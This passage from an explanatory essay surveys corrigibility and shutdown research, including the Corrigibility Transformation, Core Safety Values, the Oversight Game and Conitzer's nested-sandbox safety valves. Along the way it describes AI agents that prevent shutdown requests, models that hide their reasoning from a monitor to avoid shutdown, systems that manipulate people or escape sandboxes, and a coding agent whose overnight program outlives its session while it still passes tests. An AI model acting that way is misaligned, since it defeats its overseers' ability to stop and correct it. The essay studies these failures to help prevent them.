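
a₁ = b₁ + y₁ − c₁

The savings earn interest and are the only link to the next period, when the consumer spends everything. An analyst can therefore solve the second period for every possible amount of savings, then use those solutions to find the best c₁.

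The method is useful for the audit mainly because it shows which inputs are unconnected. If the grader's team had listed the settings file as an input, someone joining the models would have had to ask where the file came from, and would probably have found the missing arrow. But the method wouldn't help if the team had forgotten to list the file.

Benthall and Lujan's *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time. They are implementing the framework in software called scikit-agent and aim it mainly at economic policy, information system design and detailed simulations of computing infrastructure.

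### Obedience without a causal diagram

Carey and Everitt named three gaps in 2023: how to ensure the human is vigilant, how to ensure caution without knowing the human's true utility, and how to define shutdown. Several recent papers on corrigibility focus instead on obedience, and most of them use other formalisms.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, for example, uses Markov decision processes. It gives the agent a free way to refuse a stop request, so that the agent has no need to pay for another way of preventing one. It then rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

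reward = (value of the action if the agent refuses stop requests) + (δ if the agent accepts them)

The earlier example of an agent walking to a goal worth 10 illustrates this. A human tells it to stop halfway with probability 0.5, and it can pay 1 to press a button that prevents the request. If δ is 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on, refuse a request | 10 | 10 |
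| Walk on, accept a request | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse a request | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept a request | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best to keep walking and accept a request if one comes. It receives the reward when it selects the action, and it cares only about the current step, so a stop can't affect the reward. The paper doesn't use a causal influence diagram, but a diagram of that step would have no path from the action through the stop to the reward.

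The transformation doesn't discourage an agent from preventing shutdown requests when it loses nothing by doing so, so an agent whose fastest route happened to disable the off switch would still take it. In an experiment with language models, a version of the transformation applied only through the prompt greatly reduced how often the models obscured their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

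*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents. It shows that, in particular cases, designers can make the agents corrigible by giving them suitable beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is.

### Vigilance and caution as assumptions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds on the causal definitions more directly. Its agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms that reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the agent can't gain by skipping approval to do better on the task. The paper proves that such an agent is obedient in its version of the off-switch game. It then assumes vigilance and caution, and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem that shutdown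 instructability benefits the human.

The truth term addresses vigilance and the penalty for irreversible effects addresses caution, both without requiring the human's utility function. But neither is shown to guarantee the property it addresses. An agent that says nothing gets the maximum score on the truth term, because it makes no false statements, yet it may leave the human uninformed. The proof assumes caution separately rather than deriving it from the penalty.

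The paper also bounds the probability that an imperfectly trained agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. In the one-step game,

P(failure) ≤ ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are safety margins set by the weights. The error ε is the agent's shortfall from optimal behaviour plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. If each margin is 10 and ε is 0.1, the probability is at most 3%. A developer would struggle to establish such a value of ε, because it depends on the largest error over every possible history, while ordinary tests sample only some of them.

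No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the paper's definition of corrigibility. This doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent. The paper argues that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, so an auditor might restrict a claim about the coding agent to sessions of a certain length.

Human attention is another part of the vigilance problem. *The Oversight Game* studies when to apply human oversight if there isn't enough of it to check everything. In the audit, this would mean deciding which alarms the human should investigate. A good answer would make vigilance easier to achieve but wouldn't guarantee it.

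Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to avoid relying on the human's judgement at all. He points out that humans may fail to recognise when a system should be shut down, or may keep it running because it is useful. He proposes giving the system a primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being helpful, then placing it in a weak inner sandbox within a much stronger outer one, with an off switch between the two. Any dangerous ability should be enough to escape the inner sandbox, so a system that acquires one would switch itself off, while a system that can't escape would do its ordinary work.

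This proposal relies on designers, rather than a vigilant human, to foresee every dangerous ability and give the system an easy way to use each one to reach the shutdown switch. A system that can manipulate people but can't escape the inner sandbox might use people to reach the switch. The proposal also faces the problem of caution. Conitzer describes a system that works well for so long that people come to depend on it, and then finds a way to shut itself down.

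### What counts as shutting down

Conitzer's proposal also shows why the definition of shutdown matters. A system whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it and keep running. If its only goal is to be off, it may use destructive means or first build other systems to keep it off. Conitzer suggests giving the system the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on the world, but accepts that this may be hard to specify precisely.

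*Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. It also limits each requirement to specified circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. These changes help specify when an agent should shut down, but not what it has to do to count as shut down.

The framework with five utility terms requires every agent the system creates to accept shutdown too. But as printed, its one-step model counts every state that follows a human's stop command as a shutdown state. So in the model, the off switch works in every state by definition, even if the real system keeps running.

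In the coding audit, the human might stop the agent after it has scheduled a program to run overnight. If the company counts the end of the session as shutdown, the agent will pass the company's tests even though the program still runs. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the agent hasn't shut down until any other agents it started have stopped, so the company would have to decide whether the program counts as an agent and check that nothing else is still running.
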